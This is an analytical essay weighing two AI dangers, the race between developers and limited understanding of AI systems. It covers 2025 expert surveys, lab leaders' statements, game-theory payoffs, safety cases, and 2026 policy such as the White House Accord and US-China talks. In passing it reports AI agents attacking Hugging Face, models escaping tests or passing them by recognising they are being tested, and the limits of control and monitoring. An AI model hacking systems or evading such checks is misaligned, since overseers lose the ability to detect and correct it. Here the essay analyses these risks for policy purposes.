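In MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood*, mean severity is the average of the five severity levels, weighted by the probability experts gave to each. Two risks can therefore have the same score but very different chances of catastrophe. For example, a risk with an even chance of level 3 or level 4 scores 3.5, as does one with a 75% chance of level 3 and a 25% chance of level 5, but only the second could be catastrophic.

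Competition ties for the highest mean severity score, but its chance of catastrophe is only the fourth highest of the top five risks. That chance is about the same as misalignment's, which was roughly 17%, although misalignment did not make the top five by mean severity. The intervals overlap so much that the order means little. They also show only how much the averages might change with a different sample of similar experts, who could all be wrong in the same direction.

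The risk that sounds most like limited understanding is "lack of transparency or interpretability". Assuming pragmatic precautions, the panel gave all 24 risks at least a 5% chance of catastrophe and put five above 10%. Lack of transparency was not among those five, so its estimate lies between 5% and 10%. Competition, at 7%, and misalignment, at 9%, fall in the same range. The estimates for competition and lack of transparency therefore differ by at most a few percentage points.

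### Different experts rated different risks

Experts rated the severity only of risks they said they knew about. Of the 272 experts, 163 claimed expertise in transparency, more than for any other risk, while 125 claimed it in misalignment and only 68 in competitive dynamics. Saeri and colleagues warn that people may be especially worried about their own field. If the 68 competition experts are more pessimistic in general than the 163 transparency experts, competition could score higher even if everyone who knew both subjects thought it the smaller danger. The data are public, so a researcher could check this by comparing the two scores among people who rated both.

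One question asked all the experts to choose, from all 24 risks, the three that concerned them most. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 26.8% of the panel, followed by power centralisation at 23.5%. Competition, transparency and misalignment were outside the top five. This weakens the claim that experts as a whole regard the race as one of the worst risks. However, someone worried about racing might have chosen weapons instead, because the result they feared was war.

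The panel may also have been more worried than AI experts in general. Some members nominated themselves, and only 20% of the people whom the researchers invited or other members recommended took part. Only nine said they worked for a frontier AI company, so few members had inside knowledge of how developers test their models or decide when to release them.

### Where the panel counted the harm

Saeri and colleagues defined lack of transparency as difficulty in understanding or explaining how AI systems make decisions. They listed its consequences as mistrust, trouble holding people accountable, and the inability to find and correct errors. The last is close to Yudkowsky and Soares's concern, but the definition would also cover a hospital that can't explain an AI's diagnosis. One expert gave that kind of example, arguing that doctors cannot challenge recommendations they don't understand.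 Such failures can kill patients, but far fewer than a million.

Much of the argument from limited understanding appears under other headings. One panel member wrote that dangerous capabilities emerge as developers scale up their systems, which makes them hard to predict and control. Another, commenting on misalignment, said there was "no unified theory" for understanding how goals emerge. Both described gaps in knowledge, but their ratings counted towards dangerous capabilities and misalignment.

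Adding these headings together would not give the total for limited understanding, because the same disaster could fall under several of them. The chance of a catastrophe from dangerous capabilities or misalignment could range from 21.5%, if the two overlapped completely, to almost 40%, if they did not overlap at all. Both headings also include harm that has little to do with limited understanding, such as a criminal using a system that works as intended.

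The definition of competition is broader and includes the greater risk that hurried developers will release "unsafe and error-prone systems", so an accident caused by both haste and limited understanding fits easily under it. Because the list mixes causes with outcomes, each expert had to decide where to count such an accident, and the published comments show that they decided differently.

One expert gave lack of transparency a low score, reasoning that it did little harm to society by itself and that other risks on the list already covered its effects. Another raised the score for competition after deciding that severe disasters, including those from cutting corners on safety, "can be traced back" to it. Competition would probably have scored much lower if everyone had excluded later effects, and transparency might have scored much higher if everyone had included them. Saeri and colleagues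 chose comments that reflected views several experts shared, but do not report how many experts took each approach.

### What the fall with precautions means

Experts estimated that pragmatic precautions would lower the chance of catastrophe from competition by 10 percentage points, to 7%, and from misalignment by 8 points, to 9%. Saeri and colleagues did not ask which measures would work, so the larger drop for competition does not necessarily mean that it is easier to fix. They add that a risk with a high initial score has further to fall, and that some experts may have been thinking of measures already under way.

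They also described the precautions only briefly, so each expert may have imagined different policies. One thought companies could easily reduce competition among themselves by forming a jointly owned insurer to set minimum standards and police its members, but was less sure about competition between countries. Another expected much of the reduction in *misalignment* risk to come from slower AI progress and from rules that forced companies to improve their security. For that expert, at least part of the 8-point fall came from restraining the race.

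The final round ended in November 2025, before Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause and before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Had the panel known of those events, it might have scored either danger higher.

### What AI researchers think about pace and explanation

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports an October 2023 survey that asked a broader group of researchers about the two subjects separately. The 2,778 respondents had all published in leading AI journals or conferences. Most thought it unlikely that users in 2028 would be able to know the true reasons for an AI system's choices. They disagreed about whether faster or slower progress would be better for humanity, but broadly agreed that research on reducing AI risks deserved higher priority.

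This suggests that safety research is a more popular remedy than slowing down, at least among AI researchers, but it doesn't show that they consider limited understanding the greater danger. Most of them would lose nothing from more safety research, and some might be paid to do it, while slower progress could hold back their own work. A researcher might also want slower progress because of unemployment, or faster progress because of new medicines, without having a view about races. Someone can also expect systems to remain hard to explain but still think testing will make them safe enough.

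In the journal version of the paper, Katja Grace and colleagues checked whether some kinds of researcher were more likely to respond. Most groups responded at similar rates, so the survey probably represents its field better than the Delphi panel does, though its answers may be more out of date. Respondents gave machines a 50% chance of outperforming people at every possible task by 2047, 13 years earlier than in a survey just one year before. Views on the best pace of progress may have changed as well.

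AI Impacts, the research project that runs these surveys, questioned another 1,580 researchers for the 2024 edition. The headline of its *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* sums up their view of advanced AI as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". A researcher could call AI unsafe because of the race, limited understanding or both.

### Why months of discussion changed few minds

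Saeri and colleagues suggest adversarial collaboration, in which people with opposing views work together to find exactly where they differ, as a way to settle disagreements that their own method could not. Rosenberg and colleagues tried it in *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (2025) with people worried about AI and people sceptical of the danger. According to *Why They Disagree* (2025), small groups of experts spent months on the exercise and still converged very little. They differed mainly in what they expected to happen and why, and much less in their moral values.

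*Why They Disagree* reaches a similar conclusion from a different kind of evidence, the arguments that prominent optimists and pessimists made on Lex Fridman's podcast. The two groups disagreed about what intelligence is and whether people can control it. The arguments people make on a podcast may not be the ones that convinced them, but the agreement between the two methods makes the finding more credible.

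These disagreements arise before anyone ranks the race against limited understanding. Someone who expects AI to remain easy to control will think both dangers are small. Two people who each put the chance of catastrophe at 20% may still disagree completely about its source, and a comparison of worried people with sceptics is not designed to reveal that. Still, it is discouraging that people who spent months examining each other's reasons mostly kept their original views, because evidence ought to be able to settle a dispute about causes.

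### Three insiders in September 2026

Senior people at OpenAI and Anthropic spoke about both dangers within a few days of each other. OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki had warned that alignment and monitoring were not good enough to continue at full speed for much longer. He also wrote that "racing forward at all costs" seemed absurd to anyone who understood the stakes, Axios reported. For Pachocki, speed is dangerous because developers don't yet know how to align and monitor their systems. His warning implies that full speed might be acceptable if they did, but it doesn't indicate how much danger would remain if they slowed down before learning how.

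Jacob Coxon put more of the blame on the race. He left Anthropic because he did not want to contribute to its race with OpenAI, and he wrote that neither company was "acting responsibly". But he objected to the race because he thought it would produce systems that were difficult, perhaps impossible, to control. A developer with more time might achieve control if it is only difficult, but if it is impossible, ending the race would prevent a catastrophe only if everyone then decided not to build the systems.

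Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly supported Coxon and put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10%. He emphasised limited understanding, writing that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to find one. This is kinder to the company than Coxon was, although a company can do its best and still run out of time because its rivals won't wait. Hubinger did not say whether Anthropic would be on track if it had no rivals. His estimate covers both dangers, and to separate them he would have to estimate how far the risk would fall if the race ended but nobody understood AI any better, and how far if developers fully understood AI but kept racing.

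## Whether to slow the race first or study the systems first

Governments, donors and companies have to act without reliable estimates of which danger is greater. Some would first seek a common rule on the pace of development and use the extra time for research. Others would do the research first, partly because rivals may not agree to a rule until they see better evidence of danger.

### Two appeals from inside the companies

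On 28 July 2026, employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and other AI companies published a short letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, counted 1,224 signatures, and the programmer Simon Willison later counted 1,324. Dario Amodei signed it, as did OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and his predecessor, Ilya Sutskever, now at Safe Superintelligence.

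The signers were worried about automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the work of building their successors, at a time of intense competition. They wrote that society may need "the option to buy time" to address new risks and strengthen oversight (Reece, 2026). In their view, the world lacks the tools to deliberately set the pace of the whole frontier (Fortune, 2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, they argued that no company or country could slow the pace alone.

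The letter's signatories did not ask anyone to slow down yet, as Mowshowitz points out. The first step they propose is research into how to limit and check what developers do. A person could sign the letter whether they thought racing or limited understanding was the greater danger.

About six weeks later, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, arguing that companies must improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing risks can keep up. According to Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains why we must slow the pace*, his two reasons were that AI's growing ability to develop more advanced AI could push progress beyond what people can understand and control, and that the attack on Hugging Face had shown severe misalignment.

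His plan has three steps. First, each frontier developer would give independent evaluators continuing access to check its safety practices, models and training methods. Developers in democratic countries would then agree on common standards and on limits to unchecked development. Finally, democratic governments would seek cooperation with authoritarian states where feasible.

Amodei would use the extra time for more careful operations, alignment, interpretability and testing. He wants to slow down mainly because people don't understand the systems well enough, so the essay gives little support to the view that speed would be dangerous even with full understanding. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, he wrote that the risk depends on how people build and govern the systems, and he rejected the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with fixed odds of disaster.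 He also proposed principles for legislation.

Neither appeal relies on one company slowing down by itself. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported a growing consensus that no lab can risk slowing down alone. Gan's model is slightly more encouraging, since one company's restraint achieved about a quarter as much as a common rule.

### Why a developer has to be able to stop

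Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, in *Against racing to AGI*, argue that much safety research is of little use to a developer that cannot hold a system back. They use a simple model by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in which a developer has a "safety range", the highest level of capability it can handle safely, and a "capability frontier", the level it has reached. Safety research raises the safety range, capability research raises the capability frontier, and the developer learns where both are from tests and forecasts.

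Suppose a developer can safely handle systems up to level 10, and its tests show that the next one will be at level 12. The tests may prevent a disaster if the developer can wait until research has raised the safe level to 12, but if competition forces it to go ahead anyway, they provide only a warning.

Other kinds of safety research have the same weakness. Methods for controlling a possibly untrustworthy model work only up to some level of capability, so they eventually depend on someone stopping at that level. Monitoring that catches a malicious model is useful only if the developer can then withdraw the model.

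Carlsmith's model also shows the limits of restraint. A developer free to stop, but with no reliable estimate of either level, would not know when to stop. It might stop at level 4 and lose years of benefits, or continue to level 12 believing it was still at 9.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum have a second reason to want more time, which would hold even if the technical research went well. Alignment removes only one of the five routes to catastrophe on their list. The others are misuse of an obedient AGI by whoever controls it, preventive war, a series of disruptions that destroys institutions, and a gradual transfer of power to systems that each follow instructions. Countries would need laws, treaties and new institutions to deal with these, and more capable AI would not speed up that work much. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compares the slowness of political institutions to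 that of Tolkien's Treebeard.

### When holding back pays

Supporters of racing usually think each country is better off racing, whatever its rival does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum start from this view and change the payoffs in three steps. Each row of the table includes the changes from the rows above it.

| Assumption | Both hold back | Race while the rival holds back | Hold back while the rival races | Both race |
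|---|---|---|---|---|
| The usual case for racing | 3 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| A race is more dangerous than its supporters think | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| The winner gains less power than they think | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Cooperation reduces the risks further | 5 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

The payoffs change from a prisoner's dilemma, in which both countries race although both would prefer that neither did, to a stag hunt, in which each country does best by holding back if it trusts the other to do the same.

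The last change, raising the value of cooperation from 3 to 5, matters most because the case for restraint depends on it. Without it, even when the winner gains less power, a country never loses by racing and gains a point if its rival races too, so it would hold back only if it were certain that its rival would as well. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum nevertheless write that racing is no longer the dominant strategy with those payoffs. They justify the higher value by saying that cooperation would limit the dangers of AI and perhaps make war less likely, but they leave open how likely countries are to achieve cooperation.

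With the final payoffs, a country should hold back if it thinks its rival is less than two-thirds likely to race. The authors warn against giving the exact numbers much weight, and the threshold is sensitive to them. If cooperation were worth 3.5 instead of 5, the threshold would fall to one third.

They also mention in a footnote that extinction may be much worse than losing to a rival. If so, the payoff when both race should be lower than the payoff for holding back alone, and a country should hold back even if it is certain its rival will race. Whether a government accepts this depends on how dangerous it thinks the systems are, and how dangerous they actually are is a question for research.

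### A rival that may not stop

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum do not say what a country should do if its rival is certain to race no matter what, because they consider such certainty unrealistic. They think that holding back makes a rival less likely to race, while racing may convince the rival that it must race too.

In 2025 they saw no real race to AGI between countries. Governments were investing little in frontier systems, researchers still moved between leading laboratories and countries, and developers let anyone download many of the best models. They also cited research by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who found that neither China's public statements nor its known investments showed that it was pursuing such a race.

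Official statements in 2026 were less encouraging. President Trump rejected Amodei's proposal, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto Romero's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. The *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, called the proposal an attempt to curb China's development and shut it out of global AI governance. That suspicion is understandable, because slowing everyone equally would preserve the American lead. This reaction doesn't prove that China would refuse every agreement, but an agreement that keeps China behind will probably need to include something else it wants.

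A country could also try to stop its rival by force. In 2025, Dan Hendrycks and two co-authors proposed that states deter one another from building superintelligence by threatening to sabotage any project that tried. States would use covert sabotage and cyberattacks first, and missiles only as a last resort. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think this might delay superintelligence, but they are unsure whether it is worth the danger. If developers secured their data centres well enough, missiles could become the only credible threat. A state might then fire on a data centre because it wrongly believed its rival was training a dangerous system there. Sabotage also wouldn't stop improvements in chips and algorithms, so it probably wouldn't prevent superintelligence permanently.

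### Checking that others comply

Even willing rivals need a way to check on each other. Verification lets each side see whether the other is keeping an agreement, and enforcement penalizes violations. Better verification allows milder penalties. With the payoffs in the usual case for racing, a country would always hold back if racing carried an expected penalty of more than 2 points. The penalty itself would have to exceed 4 points if inspectors caught half of all violations, and 20 if they caught a tenth. In 2025, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum found few concrete proposals for penalties other than severe economic sanctions.

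Training a frontier model may continue to require very large clusters of chips, which are relatively hard to hide from inspectors. But more efficient algorithms could let developers train powerful systems on less hardware, and inspections could reveal a company's secrets to its competitors. The possibility of training on less hardware is a reason to reach an agreement soon, because one based on large data centres may be easier to check now than in ten years.

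The letter's signers face a further difficulty because they want to pace automated AI research in particular. A company can use the same chips to serve customers and to improve its next model, so counting the chips would not show an inspector which it was doing. The inspector would need records of how the company used the chips and a way to check that the company had not falsified them.

In Amodei's plan, evaluators inside the companies would provide some of this information in democratic countries. He concedes that authoritarian states would be harder to check. In a report responding to the letter, IFP, a Washington think tank, recommends preparing for this problem now. It wants the United States to use its AI dialogue with China to develop joint guidelines and prepare verification measures.

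### Whether a pause would be wasted

A pause is hard to justify if nobody knows what to learn during it. In Gan's model, a pause slightly increases risk if researchers learn nothing from it. Supporters of racing also argue that alignment research may advance mainly because capabilities do, since stronger systems are better to study and better at helping with research.

Researchers' need for stronger systems to learn from is a better argument against stopping completely than against slowing down. Suppose developers now produce a noticeably stronger generation of models every three months. If they stopped for a year, researchers would spend the whole year on one generation. If they produced one every six months instead, researchers would still see two new generations that year and would have twice as long as they do now to study each.

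However, researchers with more time would still need to know what to look for. Amodei's four areas are too broad to be a plan, and a company could work on all of them for a year without learning whether its next model was safe. A useful plan would list the specific results developers need before they train the next generation of models.

### Who would enforce the rule

A common rule gives somebody the power to decide who may build what. The US government used such power in 2026. Fortune reports that Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that officials forced OpenAI to delay the full release of GPT-5.6. These cases show that a government can hold back a model without a treaty. But officials can also use this power for reasons other than safety, such as rewarding a friendly company or keeping the strongest systems for themselves.

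The danger of concentrating power in an authority that slows the race depends on what the authority controls. An inspectorate that can only refuse permission for training runs has no powerful AI to misuse, whereas a single national project does, and there might be nobody outside the project with enough expertise to object. People who want to slow the race without concentrating power therefore have reason to prefer limiting many developers over merging them. They would still need courts or foreign inspectors to check the authority, because a government could secretly ignore the limit while enforcing it on everyone else.

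### Keeping the careful side ahead

A government that does not expect its rival to stop may prefer to stay ahead and use part of its lead for safety. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) wrote that humanity was about to receive "almost unimaginable power" and might not be mature enough to use it. According to Semafor's *Anthropic CEO Amodei warns of AI's fast-coming changes*, he argued that democracies must outpace autocracies while taking enough care to avoid catastrophe. He also supported limits on exports of advanced chips to China.

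This approach doesn't require an agreement with the rival. A country eight months ahead could hold back a system for seven months and still finish first. Export controls give the leader more time by slowing the rival, without requiring the leader to slow its own research.

The extra time improves safety only if the leader uses it for safety. A company or country afraid of losing its lead has a reason to preserve that lead instead. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said that American labs need to keep their lead because it is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. By that argument, the lead itself is the protection, so there is never a good time to give any of it up.

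The lead may also be less secure than it looks. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum report that AI companies were generally believed in 2025 to be at level two or three on a five-level security scale, where only the highest level would reliably keep out a well-resourced state. A thief who copied a model's weights could quickly erase most of the lead. Even a secure lead may be too small for lasting dominance, because the leader might need to be many generations ahead.

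Export controls can also make cooperation harder. Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, agrees with Amodei about the controls but thinks an aggressively adversarial approach is unlikely to end well. He also objects that Amodei dismissed stronger measures in January on the grounds that others would go ahead regardless, since rivals will all go ahead if they all reason this way.

In September, Amodei came closer to combining the two approaches. He still wrote that not building AI could leave it to authoritarian powers, but he wanted democratic countries to coordinate and slow down. This works as long as the slowdown is shorter than their lead. If researchers needed five years to learn how to control a superintelligence and the lead was less than one year, the careful side would have to reach an agreement with its rival or take the risk.

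### The case for starting with research

A single laboratory can study its models without permission from the US government, the Chinese government or a competitor. If it finds a better way to detect deception, it can publish the method for others to use, including developers who would never sign an agreement to slow down. Even failed research can show others which approaches to avoid, while a failed negotiation may produce nothing useful.

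Competition also gives each company reason to do less safety research than would be best for everyone, because when a company publishes a safety method, its rivals get most of the benefit without paying for the work. Governments and donors can correct this by funding the research themselves. They don't need anyone's consent to do so, although outside researchers may need companies to give them access to the strongest models.

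Research could also make an agreement easier to reach. People are more likely to accept a burdensome limit if they can see the danger, and the Hugging Face attack seems to have had some of this effect. Amodei gave it as one of his two reasons for changing his mind. The companies that signed the White House Accord two and a half weeks later promised to ensure that their models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026).

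But that evidence came from an accident, and it did not persuade everyone. Trump knew about the attack and still rejected a slowdown. Researchers will find it even harder to persuade governments with laboratory results, because critics can dismiss a controlled experiment as artificial. To justify a limit on speed, the evidence also has to show both that a model can misbehave and that developers couldn't fix the problem quickly enough without the limit.

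In *Coordinated pausing*, Alaga and Schuett proposed that developers agree in advance to test their models for dangerous capabilities and to begin a coordinated pause if a model fails. Companies might find this easier to accept than an immediate slowdown, since each could hope that the tests would find nothing. The scheme depends on tests that a dangerous model can't pass by recognising that it is being tested, so it needs better understanding of AI systems as well as cooperation.

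### Safety cases as a link between the two

A rule could also require a developer to have its safety case accepted by outside reviewers before each new step. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite work on safety cases as a starting point for international rules that would not directly limit capability.

A developer might argue that a system is safe because it is too weak to do serious harm, because safeguards would stop it if it tried, or because it would not try. Weakness is the easiest to demonstrate with tests, but that argument stops working as models improve. The developer can then rely on safeguards for a while. For a system much more capable than its makers, the developer would probably have to show that it would not try to do harm, which requires the most understanding of the system.

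Under this approach, a developer could move faster only by learning faster, so competition would give it a reason to do safety research. A pause would also be less likely to waste time, because reviewers who rejected a case would have to explain what evidence was missing.

The rule could go wrong in two ways. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right that nobody is close to understanding these systems, an honest reviewer would reject every case for a superintelligence, and the rule would become a ban of unknown length. Companies would then press for easier standards. And if each country appointed its own reviewers, the country with the most lenient ones would move fastest, so governments would still have to agree on a common standard and check that everyone followed it.

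### How research could fail or backfire

Research may arrive too late. Amodei wrote in June that AI models had gone in four years from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. A research programme that took four years to produce useful results could easily be about systems no longer in use. Companies and governments would then need more time to act on the results.

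Safety research can also make models more capable. Training on human preferences helped models do what users intended and made them much easier to sell. An AI system that can do alignment research by itself can probably do capability research too. In Gan's model, companies use part of any improvement in safety research to speed up.

Learning to control AI systems can make their misuse more likely. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that some AI risks may be negatively correlated, so learning that a takeover by misaligned AI is unrealistic could mean that catastrophic misuse is more likely. For example, a dictator would have little use for a powerful system that might turn on him, but he would have a much stronger reason to build one if researchers learned to make such systems reliably obedient.

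The research might also give developers false confidence. Suppose that one new model in five is dangerous and that a developer believes its tools catch 90% of the dangerous ones and never raise a false alarm. The developer would then estimate that a model that passes has about a 2.4% chance of being dangerous. If the tools actually catch only half of the dangerous models, the chance is about 11%. A developer willing to accept a 5% risk would therefore release the model, even though the true risk is above its limit. Without the tools, it would have estimated a 20% risk and held the model back, so even tools that catch half of the dangerous models could cause a dangerous release.

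This is a reason to test the tools, for instance on models with planted faults, rather than to stop developing them. But proper testing takes time, and a company under pressure to release a model may accept a good first result.

### How far the two compete for resources

Slowing the race and studying the systems only partly compete, because they need different resources. An interpretability researcher can't quickly become an arms-control negotiator. A diplomat's contacts in Beijing are of no use in a laboratory, so a government that moved all its negotiators into research would gain little research. Similarly, a lobbying campaign can't use computing time that a company has donated for experiments.

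Some resources can go either to slowing the race or to studying the systems. Donors can move money between the two, though only as fast as the people working on each can use it. Engineers who know how companies train large models could design safety experiments or ways to verify an agreement to slow down. The heads of AI companies get only a few meetings with a president, so it matters which goal they ask for help with.

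Political attention may be the hardest resource to share between slowing the race and studying the systems. In November, Representative Yassamin Ansari said that Congress must pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence, and that it couldn't wait until 2027 (VOA, *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*). If Congress had just passed a law on audits, it might feel that it had dealt with the problem and ignore her. Equally, the new auditors might make a pause easier to enforce. The outcome probably depends on whether the audit law gives officials powers that a later law could use.

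In its report, IFP asks Congress to ensure that companies can build data centres in America. It also recommends that countries with national AI institutes work together on guidelines for automated AI research and on technical means of verification. A government could do all of this in the same year, although the data centres would probably speed up development and the verification work would make it easier to slow down.

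The two goals conflict once a powerful system is nearly ready and the tests are inconclusive. Someone then has to decide whether to go ahead or stop, and more money would not make it possible to do both. Before then, work that serves both goals, such as placing evaluators inside companies or reviewing safety cases, is an attractive use of flexible resources.

### What the White House Accord requires

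The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and the heads of six companies signed on 29 September 2026, covers how companies supervise their models but does not address how fast they develop them. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes four layers of supervision. Each company promises to monitor its models during training and use, and to have an internal team check that the monitoring works. An independent auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment, and a committee of the board oversees the process.

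These measures could have helped in the Hugging Face case, where people at OpenAI saw warning signs but did not pass them on. They would do less about faults that nobody knows how to detect. Auditors assess whether a company's controls work as intended, which they can do even if nobody can explain why the model behaves as it does.

Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord does not establish a common government-appointed auditor or specify a single testing method. The companies will meet to develop standards and best practices. Until they do, one auditor could approve controls that another would reject, and outsiders would find it hard to compare results.

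Members of Trump's AI task force met the companies on 3 December to set dates. Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reported that the companies had agreed that by 31 December they would form their internal teams, hire external auditors and announce how they will put their controls in place. They committed to having minimum standards for those controls by 31 January 2027, and will "aim" to have a board committee meet by then. Auditors could therefore start work a month before the minimum standards are due.

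The accord is voluntary, but its text says it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" later. Trump has also created a Super Intelligence Force, announced on 4 October, to coordinate federal policy. It has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities, so the report would be due around the beginning of February 2027.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in September to begin a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that it would meet by November. Bessent described the dialogue's aims in a speech on 10 November, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the two countries to share good practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in control of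 them. They had also agreed to set up a direct channel to warn each other of serious incidents.

Both measures could improve understanding. If one country's model escaped from a test, a detailed warning might help the other country prevent the same failure. But EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public explanation of who would staff the alert channel or what would happen after an alert. Without an agreed definition of a serious incident, each government can exclude its own embarrassing failures.

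Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to iDNES.cz's *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*, Trump said afterwards that both wanted at least minimal safeguards but had not discussed definitions. Bessent said the next day that they had also agreed no major military operation should begin without human involvement. VOA noted that no written statement after the talks included this agreement. If both sides kept to it, it would reduce the danger that competing armies hand decisions to machines, but it would not affect how fast companies build stronger models.

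The two governments have moved no closer to agreement on the speed of AI development. Three days before the summit, the US Commerce Department tightened its limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. At the summit, Trump said that the United States opposed "anything to control or stifle" superintelligence, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). Xi has called for AI development to be a "symphony of international cooperation", but he mainly means open models and wider access for poorer countries, which would do nothing to slow development.

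Trump and Xi could talk again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, as The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reported. As a modest next step, they could say what counts as a serious incident and who will answer the call. They could then ask their technical experts to test ways of checking each other's data centres, as IFP recommends. Neither government would have to promise to slow down before it knew whether it could trust the other to do the same.
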